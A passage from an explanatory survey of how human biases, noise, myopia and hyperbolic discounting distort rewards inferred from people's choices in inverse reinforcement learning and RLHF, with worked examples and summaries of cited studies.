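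Skalse and Abate's weaker guarantee covers the harmless case. If the best action is always the most likely one, the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one. This guarantee applies only to the environment where the observer watched the person, and it doesn't cover choices between policies that aren't the best.

An observer can detect uneven noise if they also see direct choices between the two goods. The person values them equally and picks each half the time, but inferred values of 3 and 1 predict that they will pick the money 88% of the time. The observer can't detect this mismatch if the data contain only separate choices about money and about health.

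### Errors in the same direction

Random slips matter less as choices accumulate, because they don't favour the same wrong option every time. But many people share some errors of judgment that consistently favour the same wrong option.

Anchoring occurs when a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes it as one of the most robust and widely replicated findings about human decisions. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses the classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman as a benchmark. In that experiment, the anchor shifted people's answers by 20 percentage points.

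The conjunction fallacy is the belief that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination. Most judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

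People who neglect base rates ignore how common something is. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has an illness, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill, because false alarms greatly outnumber real cases. A person who neglects the base rate may put the chance at 95%.

Insensitivity to scale means that people value something hardly more when there is much more of it. For example, they would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. This usually weakens a preference without reversing it. Raters still prefer the plan that saves more birds, but the inferred gap is so small that slightly better writing in the other plan can outweigh it.

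### When a shared error outvotes the truth

Whether a shared error reverses the inferred preference depends on how many people make it. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 2 units better than a tempting wrong one, and β = 1. Raters without the bias choose the wrong answer 12% of the time, and raters with the bias always choose it. If a fifth of raters have the bias, the wrong answer gets about 30% of the labels, and the inferred gap falls from 2 units to 0.87. If more than 43% have the bias, the wrong answer gets most of the labels, and the observer infers that the wrong answer is better.

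In the training data of Horter and colleagues, three out of four labels favour the worse answer. The inferred advantage of the better answer is then ln(1/3)/β, or −1.10/β, which has the wrong sign for any positive β. More data only makes the observer more confident in the wrong sign. With β = 1, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from −2.1 to −0.1 with 20 labels, and from −1.2 to −1.0 with 2,000.

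Majority votes have the same weakness. If each of 25 raters independently has a 75% chance of being right, the majority is right 99.7% of the time. If a shared error lowers each rater's chance to 25%, the majority is right 0.3% of the time. Hiring more raters therefore helps against random mistakes, but it makes the vote less accurate when a bias is widespread.

### Judging an experience by its peak and its end

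When people compare whole experiences, they tend to follow the peak-end rule, judging each one by its most intense moment and its last one and giving little weight to how long it lasted. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked people to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, the same people held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15 °C. The extra 30 seconds were still painful, though less so for most of them. When they later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one.

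Suppose each second at 14 °C causes 8 units of discomfort and each second of the warmer ending causes 6. The short trial then causes 480 units in total and the long one 660. But the worst and last moments average 8 in the short trial and 7 in the long one, so a person who judges by these two moments prefers the long trial.

An observer who assumes that people add up reward over time, as in the standard formula for comparing video clips, will badly misread this choice. Both trials share the same first 60 seconds, so they differ only in the reward for the long trial's last 30 seconds. Because most people chose the long trial, the observer infers that this reward is positive and concludes that people enjoy holding a hand in 15 °C water. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would keep the hand in the water as long as it could.

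Whether the choice is a mistake depends partly on what people want from an experience. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) argue that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse overall, a rule they say has "the force of a logical principle". Psychologists distinguish experienced utility, which is how good each moment feels, from remembered utility, which is how good the episode seems afterwards. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why sports fans complain about details of their visit but still rate it highly overall. Someone who travels for the memories could reasonably accept a dull week for a splendid last day, and the peak-end rule would then partly describe their tastes. This defence is less convincing for extra pain with no other benefit.

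The peak-end effect is well established. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled earlier studies and found that it was large, and stronger than the effects of duration or of how the experience began. Outside the laboratory, *Which Moments Matter?* (2026) compared passengers' ratings during public transport trips with their ratings afterwards, and found that the worst moment and the end best predicted the overall score. It also cites an earlier study of travellers in which an average weighted by duration predicted satisfaction better than the peak-end rule.

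Conversations with chatbots may follow a different pattern. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) measured how far the sentiment of people's messages departed from what their opening response suggested. Departures in the first and last messages explained changes in happiness, with weights of 2.20 and 0.97. The middle messages had a weight of 0.55, not clearly different from zero. An observer who replaced the sum of rewards with the peak and the end would miss the strong effect of the beginning.

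This correction is unnecessary when the peak, the end and the total all rank the options the same way. That is more likely for clips of one or two seconds than for long conversations, where a good ending can follow many bad turns.

### Fitting one β to a biased person

An observer without a good model of a bias can still estimate how unreliable the person is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this helps. Its simulated people moved through grid worlds in which each cell's colour determined its reward. Each person first gave five responses for each of four reward functions that the observer knew, and the observer chose the rationality level β that best explained those responses. The observer then used this β to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses.

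Fitting β can still matter, because the result that a wrong β only changes the scale assumes unlimited data and allows any reward function. This observer had five responses and a fixed list of 1,000 candidates. Suppose there are only two candidates, one in which A is 1 unit better than B and one in which it is 1 unit worse. A is really better, but the person slips once and picks B. If the observer started out undecided and assumes β = 0.5, the wrong candidate becomes 1.65 times as likely as the right one. With β = 5, it becomes 148 times as likely. Ghosal and colleagues likewise found that overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, and they recommend erring on the low side.

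They then gave the simulated people biases that the observer didn't know about. Some discounted the future too steeply. Others gave too much weight to intense moments, and in the extreme case judged a route only by its best moment, which models the peak part of the peak-end rule but not the end part. For both biases, an observer who fitted β to demonstrations lost less value than one who assumed β = 1. For people who were too optimistic about what would happen, fitting β made no difference. Even where fitting helped, an observer who knew the exact bias often did much better.

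One reason for the difference is that the best β for a short-sighted person was about the same whatever the reward function, so the value from the calibration tasks carried over to the new task. For an optimist, the best β varied more between reward functions. When the optimism was extreme, the Boltzmann model didn't fit the behaviour well with any reward function on the list.

When short-sighted people discounted with γ = 0.1, the observer did worse than one who knew the bias, even though β was stable and the model fitted well. Almost every candidate reward function explained the behaviour equally well, so the observer couldn't tell from the data which was right.

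Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Fitting β helped when participants steered through the grid with slippery controls, but made little difference when they compared routes, which they did almost perfectly. The procedure requires people to pursue goals that the researchers assign. People can easily do this with coloured squares, but it is hard to see how anyone could adopt made-up values about medical care or politics for calibration.

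### A separate β for each comparison

When Horter and colleagues adjusted β for each comparison, the second language model acted as a judge. It estimated the probability D that the chosen answer reflected a bias, and β followed from it:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

On their larger data set, they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. With these values, a comparison with D = 0.1 gets a β of almost exactly 1 and one with D = 0.7 gets about 0.0001, so the method nearly deletes the comparisons that look biased.

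When the inferred gap between two answers starts at zero, each label moves it towards the answer that label favours, in proportion to the label's β. If three labels favour the worse answer and one favours the better answer, inference recovers the right preference only if the one correct label has more than three times the β of each of the others, which is impossible when all four share a single β.

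An experiment on the smaller data set is consistent with this calculation. When the judge's score depended only on whether the question tended to provoke a bias, both answers to a question got similar values of β, and the trained model was right 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% when β was fixed at 1. When the score depended on the chosen answer, the model was right 54.6% of the time.

For the main experiment, Horter and colleagues turned each of about 29,000 test questions, covering 29 biases, into a choice between its least and most biased answers. They generated the preference labels themselves, in fixed proportions. The table gives the share of correct answers after training.

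| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, the fixed-β model was right about half the time, as the formula predicts for an inferred gap of zero. With three biased labels for each correct one, it was right only 1.8% of the time, whereas a model that imitated the labels would be right 25% of the time. The fixed-β model did worse because training pushed it towards the answer with the higher inferred reward, which was the biased one.

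The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β for the 21 biases it recognised in over 85% of cases, but there was essentially no gain for the four it recognised in under 55%. The judge also needed correction. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where its verdicts were consistently backwards, and reversed them.

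These results show that the method can undo an error of known size when something else can identify it. They don't show how often real annotators make such errors, because the researchers chose the proportions. Every question also had an answer that counted as correct, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when the judge mistakes an unusual taste for a bias and discards it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism. Real errors may also be harder to spot than the ones in this test, which was designed around well-known biases that a language model has probably read about in training.

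### Shared errors among real annotators

Studies of paid annotators have found mistakes so common that the majority chose the wrong label. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had written them all and planted errors in some. Annotators caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Fitting the Boltzmann model with β = 1 to this share gives the wrong label a value 0.8 units higher than the right one.

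Many of the errors in the 31% look like the result of shared ignorance rather than anchoring, though shared ignorance has the same effect on a majority vote as a shared bias. In one table, the suggested figure was correct, but seeing why required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of annotators accepted it. If they had simply been following the suggestions, most would have accepted this one too. Paying a bonus to the most accurate annotators didn't help. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong also made little difference, although the researchers had expected this first impression to last.

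*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides clearer evidence of anchoring because some of its annotators saw no suggestions. Its 410 participants labeled the themes in quotes from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Of the labels that GPT-4 suggested for the New York conversations, 40% were also chosen by a majority of five annotators who hadn't seen them. When annotators did see the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them. In one version, the suggested labels were already highlighted on the screen, so a default effect may have added to the anchoring.

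The effect was large enough to change what a researcher would conclude about the speakers. Without suggestions, annotators found 4 quotes in which people said they had based their vaccination decision on data, compared with 19 when suggestions were shown. The themes were open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show which count was closer to the truth. Some annotators may have learned from the suggestions, since those who saw them reported understanding the task better. But all five annotators of a quote saw the same suggestions, so their agreement was no longer independent evidence.

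Annotators can also be inconsistent in a particular direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

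The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were only noise, removing the least consistent annotators would leave the average rating about the same. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency and that a standard noise model is poorly suited to it.

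Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so their consistency may not reflect better judgment. The comparison of equivalent prompts also used only three pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models with separate parameters for each annotator and each item could capture much of the structure, and say that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators would improve the trained reward models.

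Annotators' preference for longer answers shows how hard it can be to decide what to correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which people tended to choose the longer of two answers. The difference can be small: *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were, on average, only about 2.87 words longer than rejected ones. But a reward model that learns even a slight bonus for length can do harm, because further training can make answers much longer than any the annotators compared.

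Some people prefer longer answers because they want more detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward models worse at predicting people's choices. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. Reward models can also learn to reward qualities that people don't prefer. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), most human raters preferred an answer with specific technical details, but the reward model gave a higher score to a vague list of broad topics.

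## Myopia: looking only a few steps ahead

Someone who looks only a few steps ahead can rank nearby rewards correctly and still pass up a much better one further off. An observer who assumes the person looked further will conclude they didn't want the better reward. The size of this error depends mostly on where the rewards lie, because short-sightedness changes a comparison only when one reward comes later than the other.

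### Two forms of short-sightedness

A planning horizon is the number of steps ahead a person takes into account. Someone with a cut-off horizon of h steps discounts normally up to that point and ignores everything after it, while someone whose discount factor γ is too low considers the whole future but gives distant rewards too little weight. With γ = 0.7, a reward keeps 34% of its weight after three steps, 17% after five and 3% after ten. With a cut-off horizon of three steps, a reward keeps almost all of its weight at the third step and none at the fourth.

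Suppose a reward of 1 lies one step away and a reward of 3 lies five steps away, and the person can have only one of them. With γ = 0.7, the near reward is worth 0.7 and the far one 3 × 0.7⁵ = 0.50, so the person takes the near one. An observer knows that the near reward is 1, assumes γ = 0.99, and wants to find the value x of the far one. On that assumption, taking the near reward makes sense only if

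0.99 > 0.99⁵ · x

so the observer concludes that x is less than 1/0.99⁴, or about 1.04.

A person who sees only three steps ahead also takes the near reward, and would do so whether the far one were worth 3, 300 or nothing. Their choice contains no information about the far reward's value, x, but the observer still concludes that x is below 1.04. With the right human model, the observer would conclude only that x is below 4.16 for a person with γ = 0.7, and nothing about x for a person with a three-step horizon.

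Allowing for random error doesn't correct the inference. With β = 1, the person with γ = 0.7 takes the near reward 55% of the time, and an observer who uses the Boltzmann model with γ = 0.99 infers that the far reward is worth 0.84. The person with the three-step horizon takes the near reward 73% of the time, and the observer infers that the far reward is worth exactly 0.

An assistant that relied on either estimate would fetch the near reward. If the person would, on reflection, weigh the future with γ = 0.99, the near reward is worth 0.99 units to them and the far reward 2.85. A coin toss between the two would give them 1.92 on average, so ignoring the myopia is worse here than choosing at random.

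The error disappears if the two rewards are equally distant. Discounting then shrinks both by the same factor, so the person prefers the reward of 3 and the observer ranks the two correctly. In the Boltzmann model, the observer underestimates the gap between the rewards, but this is the same harmless change of scale that a wrong β causes. The exception is when both rewards lie beyond a cut-off horizon, because the person then chooses at random and the observer infers that the rewards are equally good.

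Mild myopia causes only a small error in this example, even when the distances differ. A person with γ = 0.98 and β = 1 takes the far reward 85% of the time, and the observer infers a value of 2.86 instead of 3.

### Myopia or a taste for early rewards

Some people want their rewards early and don't want to be more patient. Someone who doubts they will be around in five years may reasonably prefer a small benefit now. If they use a discount factor of γ = 0.7 and stand by it, that discount factor is part of what they want, but they make the same choices as someone who discounts that steeply by mistake.

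An observer cannot distinguish these two people by their choices alone, because both discount by a constant factor and never change their minds merely because time has passed. The observer needs other evidence, such as whether the person later regrets the choice.

A cut-off horizon is easier to detect. One test is to make the far reward larger. If it rises from 3 to 5, the person with γ = 0.7 switches to it, because it is now worth 0.84, while the person with the three-step horizon doesn't react. Another test is to wait. Suppose the small reward is two steps away and the large one four. A person who sees three steps ahead prefers the small one, but a step later both are in view and they prefer the large one. (Hyperbolic discounting, the subject of the next section, produces reversals in the opposite direction.)

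Assuming the wrong γ can do harm even if wanting rewards early is a real preference. In the first example, an assistant that believes the far reward is worth 0.84 will fetch the near one, which is what a person with a γ of 0.7 wants. But if both rewards later become available at the same distance, the assistant will still choose the one worth 1 over the one worth 3, because it mistook the person's impatience for not valuing the far reward much.

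### Why any error in γ can be too large

In the example, a slightly wrong γ made the inferred reward only slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that this isn't guaranteed in general. Their theorem covers every human model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including the Boltzmann model and the assumption of perfect choice. It requires only that actions make some difference to what happens next. If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards isn't guaranteed to stay below 0.5. For comparison, two unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart.

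Potential shaping attaches a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each situation, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a version of the earlier break-room example scaled up a hundred times, the room has a potential of 1,000 and everywhere else has 0. With γ = 0.90, the agent gains 900 units on entering and loses 1,000 on leaving one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 900, so the two cancel.

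Now suppose the smoker's discount factor is really 0.89. The later loss then counts for only 890, and each visit brings a net gain of 10 units. In general, if the observer assumes γ₁ and the person has γ₂, the shaping term splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping for γ₂ and changes nothing for this person. The remainder, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), is a real bonus for reaching s′. The observer can't detect this bonus from the data, because under γ₁ all reward functions that differ only by shaping predict the same behaviour.

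The bonus can be large even when γ₁ and γ₂ are close, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. A potential of 100,000 for the break room gives a net gain of 1,000 per visit, and a potential of −100,000 gives a net loss of 1,000. As Φ grows in magnitude, the bonus outweighs the rest of the reward function. Either a huge positive potential or a huge negative one must then make the inferred reward at least as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function would be.

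Judging the result by the observer's discount factor instead of the person's doesn't help. In that case the hidden bonus is in the person's own reward function. Skalse and Abate show that some reward function and its negative would make this person behave identically, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders under the observer's γ. The distance between them is 1, so any answer the observer gives is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

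### Restricting the permitted rewards

The theorem assumes that the reward function can take any form. An observer can avoid the problem by ruling out strange reward functions, such as one in which a smoker gains 900 units by entering a room and loses 1,000 by leaving it. Assuming that the person has a strong preference isn't enough, because a hidden bonus can be added to a strong preference as easily as to a weak one. The restriction has to exclude pairs of reward functions that differ by shaping.

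The two-reward example has such a restriction, because the observer knows that the near reward is 1 and all other steps are worth 0, so only x is unknown. Shaping that adds 1 unit to the far reward and keeps the empty steps at 0 must also add γ⁴ units to the near reward, or 0.96 units with γ = 0.99. This is impossible here because the near reward is known. Each possible x therefore leads to different behaviour, and a small error in γ produces only a small error in x. Hong and colleagues' bound for a wrong discount factor relies on a similar assumption, that a single set of parameters fits best.

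Limiting the size of the potentials also works. If no potential exceeds 10 and the two discount factors differ by 0.01, the hidden bonus is at most 0.1 per step. Skalse and Abate mention restricting the rewards themselves, but warn that this isn't straightforward, because the true reward function has to be among those the observer permits. Such a restriction would exclude the reward function of someone who really does dread leaving the break room.

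Watching several people who want the same thing but look different distances ahead also narrows the possibilities. A shaping term that cancels for a person with γ = 0.90 leaves a bonus for a person with γ = 0.89, which would show in the second person's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies this kind of data. In its medical example, some practitioners wean patients more aggressively than others because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

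Guessing the discount factors is still unsafe, even with the extra data. For a close relative of the Boltzmann model, the paper proves that if the discount factors are wrong, either no reward function reproduces the experts' behaviour, which alerts the observer to the mistake, or exactly one does, apart from an added constant. That reward function may not be the true one, and the observer would have no warning because it fits the behaviour perfectly.

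### Biases as changes to one equation

These results show what can go wrong in the worst case. To find out what happens in more ordinary ones, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with known rewards and known biases in *Human Irrationality*. They started from the Bellman update, a standard method for working out how good each situation is:

V_new(s) = max over a of Σ τ(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V_old(s′)]

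The value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, averaged over what might happen if the person takes the best available action. If all values start at 0 and are updated repeatedly with this rule, the first update finds the best reward within one step, the second finds the best total within two steps, and so on. A rational planner repeats the update until the values stop changing. Stopping after h updates models a person who looks only h steps ahead.

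Chan and colleagues created other biases by changing other parts of the same equation.

| Part of the update | What changes | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Becomes a weighted average | Random error |
| Chances of each outcome | Become too favourable, too gloomy or too controllable | Optimism, pessimism, illusion of control |
| Reward | Losses weigh more or less than gains | Distorted view of gains and losses |
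| Sum of present and future | Becomes the larger of the two | Judging by the best moment |
| Discounting | Lower γ, fewer passes or a hyperbolic formula | Myopia, hyperbolic discounting |

They measured the observer's success by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer finally gives to the true reward function. A log loss of 0 means the observer is certain and right.

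The first tests used 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three situations carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and knew the person's bias exactly. For every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, the observer learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of the bias. The advantage grew with the amount of data.

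Many strengths of bias made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, and the statistical comparison used the best strength of each type. So the result doesn't mean that biased people's preferences are generally easier to infer.

### When short-sighted behaviour reveals more

A gridworld experiment shows where the extra information comes from. The simulated person walked on slippery ice towards one of two rewards while avoiding a hole with a penalty of 10 units. In one layout, a rational person always took a detour around the hole to the larger reward of 4, whether the smaller one was worth 0 or 1. A person who planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward if it was worth anything. An observer could therefore work out whether the smaller reward had any value from the short-sighted person's route, but not from the rational person's.

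In the earlier example with rewards one and five steps away, the three-step planner's behaviour revealed nothing about the far reward. The two results are consistent because myopia makes behaviour depend more on rewards within the planning horizon and less, or not at all, on those beyond it. So whether an observer with the right model gains or loses information depends on which rewards they are uncertain about.

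Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation. A driver wanted to merge into the right-hand lane, which contained two slower cars, while staying close to a target speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 short time steps ahead, took the first planned action and then planned again. The observer had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to speed.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of inferred to true weights | Return when optimising inferred weights |
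|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

An observer who has seen nothing and considers the four weights equally likely has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching the driver at a horizon of 7 therefore taught the observer almost nothing, because the driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight. At horizons of 3 and 5, a driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front. The figures match a count of the weights consistent with what the driver did. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking, two remain possible whether or not the driver overtakes, and the log loss is 0.693. If only one does, the average log loss is 0.824.

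The last two columns come from a different method, which gives a single estimate of all the weights. A similarity of 1 means the estimated weights are in the right proportions, and a return of 1 means optimising them produces the best possible drive. At a horizon of 7, the weights were badly wrong but the return was still 0.856, so a large error in the reward caused only a moderate loss on this road. These figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers started its search from the true weights.

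An observer who only wants to copy the person in the same setting doesn't need the extra information, but Chan and colleagues point out that it can become necessary when the environment changes. If a person always takes the safe route to a reward, an assistant can copy them without knowing the reward's size, but it needs to know the size if the safe route closes and the only other route is risky.

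### Using the wrong model of a short-sighted person

In all of these tests, the observer knew the person's bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume the Boltzmann model with β = 10 instead, the results became much worse in both the random problems and the driving simulation. Using the wrong model worsened the results far more than any difference between the biases did. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the initial guess.

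This is possible because log loss heavily penalises confidence in a wrong answer. With four equally likely candidates, the initial guess gives the truth a probability of 25% and a log loss of 1.39. If the person's behaviour misleads the observer into lowering that probability to 1%, the log loss rises to 4.6. In the gridworld, for example, a person who planned at most four steps ahead walked to the lower reward because the upper one was beyond that range. A Boltzmann observer inferred that the lower reward could not be much smaller than the upper one, and grew more certain of this with each step the person took.

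Log loss measures how far the observer's beliefs are from the truth. A bad log loss is not in itself catastrophic in the sense used here, because a confident wrong belief may still lead to a good action. The gridworld error could do real harm, though, because an assistant that can reach both rewards might choose the wrong one.

The observer didn't need to know the exact form of the myopia. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still gave much better results than the Boltzmann model. The observer also did better when the person had a cut-off horizon and the observer assumed a low γ, or the other way round. This is encouraging, since nobody is likely to know a real person's exact horizon. But each simulated person had only one bias, and it stayed the same throughout.

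### How far ahead people look

People vary in how far ahead they plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments on planning depth. In one by Quentin Huys and colleagues, models that looked only part of the way ahead explained people's choices better than a model that searched to the end. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues found that people plan less deeply under time pressure, and that a mixture of several depths fitted their choices better than any single depth. Other researchers found that people adjust their planning depth to the demands of the task, and that expert players of a game look further ahead than beginners.

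Huys and colleagues also found that a large loss can stop people from thinking further along the same path. This would mislead an observer even if the person otherwise planned far ahead. Suppose a path starts with a loss of 5 units and then leads to a reward of 20. Someone who stops thinking at the loss rejects the path without considering the reward. An observer who assumes full planning would then conclude that the person values the reward at no more than about 5.

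Kim and colleagues built a method, SC-AIRL, that lets the horizon change from moment to moment. It extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which alternates between training a reward function to score a participant's actions above an imitating program's and training the program to earn more of that reward. SC-AIRL uses several programs for each participant, which share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps. Another network, trained afterwards, sets how much weight each program gets in each situation.

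They tested it on two sets of recorded games. In one, 52 people crossed roads full of traffic within 30 seconds, and the programs looked between 2 and 10 steps ahead. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and scored more for going faster, and the programs looked 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead. The table gives the share of participants' actions that each method predicted correctly in games not used to train it.

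| Method | Pedestrian task | Highway task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL, unlimited horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One program with a limited horizon | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several horizons, weights fixed for each game | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL, weights vary with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Modeling limited foresight improved prediction on both tasks, but it may not account for the whole improvement. SC-AIRL combines four programs, whereas the standard method has one, and a mixture can predict better simply because it is more flexible. In one training run on the highway task, giving the four programs equal weights at all times raised accuracy from 0.624 to 0.688, compared with 0.720 for the full method. Testing a reward-learning method that mixed several programs with unlimited horizons would have separated the two explanations, but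 the comparison didn't include one.

On the highway task, both versions of AIRL also score lower than a simple rule that always predicts the participant will do nothing. That rule scores 0.794, because participants pressed nothing on 79.4% of the steps in the unseen games.

### Why the learned rewards hardly changed

SC-AIRL and the standard method learned similar rewards, with a correlation of about 0.75 on the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway task. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training with the same method, the correlation between runs was 0.80 to 0.85 on the pedestrian task and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway task. Allowing for limited foresight therefore changed the reward slightly on the pedestrian task, and no more than repeating the training did on the highway task. The two methods should have learned quite different rewards if ignoring myopia distorts the inferred reward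 as badly as it did in the simulations.

One likely reason is that each program also learned to estimate the value of whatever lay beyond its horizon. Kim and colleagues show that if these estimates were perfect, the length of the horizon would not change, on average, how good an action looked. In the example with rewards one and five steps away, someone who plans three steps ahead but has a good sense of what lies beyond would take the reward of 3. Experienced players plausibly plan this way, but this is much milder than the myopia that Chan and colleagues simulated.

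The researchers also supplied part of the reward themselves. In every version of AIRL, the programs received a fixed reward at the end of a game, such as up to 100 units for crossing the road in time or a loss of 50 for a crash on the highway. AIRL therefore didn't have to infer the value of reaching the other side or avoiding a crash, which are the distant consequences a short-sighted model is most likely to get wrong.

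The games themselves may limit the error that myopia can cause. A collision, the worst outcome, happens soon after the move that causes it, so even a short planning horizon usually includes it. Myopia distorts the inferred reward when people choose between a small reward now and a large one much later, as with smoking and health, and a game that lasts half a minute has few such choices.

The agreement between the methods is also weaker than it sounds. In a problem with a single decision, a correlation of 0.75 between two reward functions corresponds to a STARC distance of 0.35, and a correlation of 0.80 to a distance of 0.32. This conversion is only a rough guide for games with many steps, but it suggests that even repeated runs of one method may rank policies differently. That variation could hide an effect of myopia.

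Above all, nobody knows what the participants' true reward functions were. The two methods may agree because they make the same mistake, since both learned from the same games with the same fixed rewards. Better prediction doesn't show that a reward function is right either, because a wrong one can predict behaviour well in the setting where the observer learned it. Kim and colleagues accept this limit and treat the learned reward as a description of a participant within one game, without trying to use it in another.

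Researchers could use simulated players with known rewards and horizons to test whether SC-AIRL infers rewards more accurately than the standard method. With real players, they could place a small reward nearby and a larger one further off, infer the value of each, and then offer both at the same distance. If the standard method had treated short-sightedness as dislike of the larger reward, it would wrongly predict that players choose the smaller one.

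### Short horizons in route prediction

A short horizon can work well on a large scale when the only aim is to predict behaviour. Kim and colleagues cite work by Matt Barnes and colleagues on inverse reinforcement learning for Google Maps, which uses a receding horizon. A planner with a receding horizon looks a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step and then looks ahead again from the new position, as the simulated driver in the merging task does. The method predicted people's routes at least as well with a horizon of ten steps as with an unlimited one.

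This doesn't show that drivers think only ten steps ahead, because a shorter horizon can improve the results even if the people in the data plan perfectly. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when demonstrations are scarce, assuming a shorter horizon or a lower γ makes the learned reward generalise better to situations the observer hasn't seen. A longer horizon allows more complicated policies, so an observer with little data fits random quirks of the sample. The paper therefore recommends learning the horizon together with the reward and choosing the horizon that works best. A horizon chosen this way depends on the amount of data as well as the person's foresight, so an observer can't use it alone to tell how short-sighted the person is.

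## Hyperbolic discounting: preferences that reverse as the moment nears

Someone with a low but constant discount factor may choose earlier rewards, but sticks to a plan unless something new comes up. Many people instead decide on Friday to start running on Monday, then on Monday would rather start next week, though the only change is that the effort is now close. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor can't attribute this reversal to impatience, and has to explain it by what the person likes.

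### Three ways to discount

Exponential discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Hyperbolic discounting gives it a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. The present-bias form gives an immediate reward its full weight and every later reward a weight of bγᵗ, where the present-bias factor b is usually between 0 and 1. (Economists write b as β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

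Evans and colleagues give an example that works with k = 1 and delays measured in days. Someone who can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow takes the $100, because a one-day delay halves the value of the $110 to $55. If both payments come 30 days later, the $100 counts as 100/31, or $3.23, and the $110 as 110/32, or $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one. But when day 30 arrives, the first comparison applies again and the person takes the $100.

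An exponential discounter's preference never reverses this way. The extra day multiplies the value of the larger payment by γ whether it falls tomorrow or a month from now, so the comparison is always between 100 and 110γ. Only the formula γᵗ has this property. Under any other, an extra day removes a larger share of a reward's weight at one date than at another, so there are always two rewards that the person will rank one way from a distance and the other way up close. In the example, the extra day leaves 50% of the weight now and 97% a month ahead. The smaller payment is 91% of the larger, which is between those percentages, so the preference reverses.

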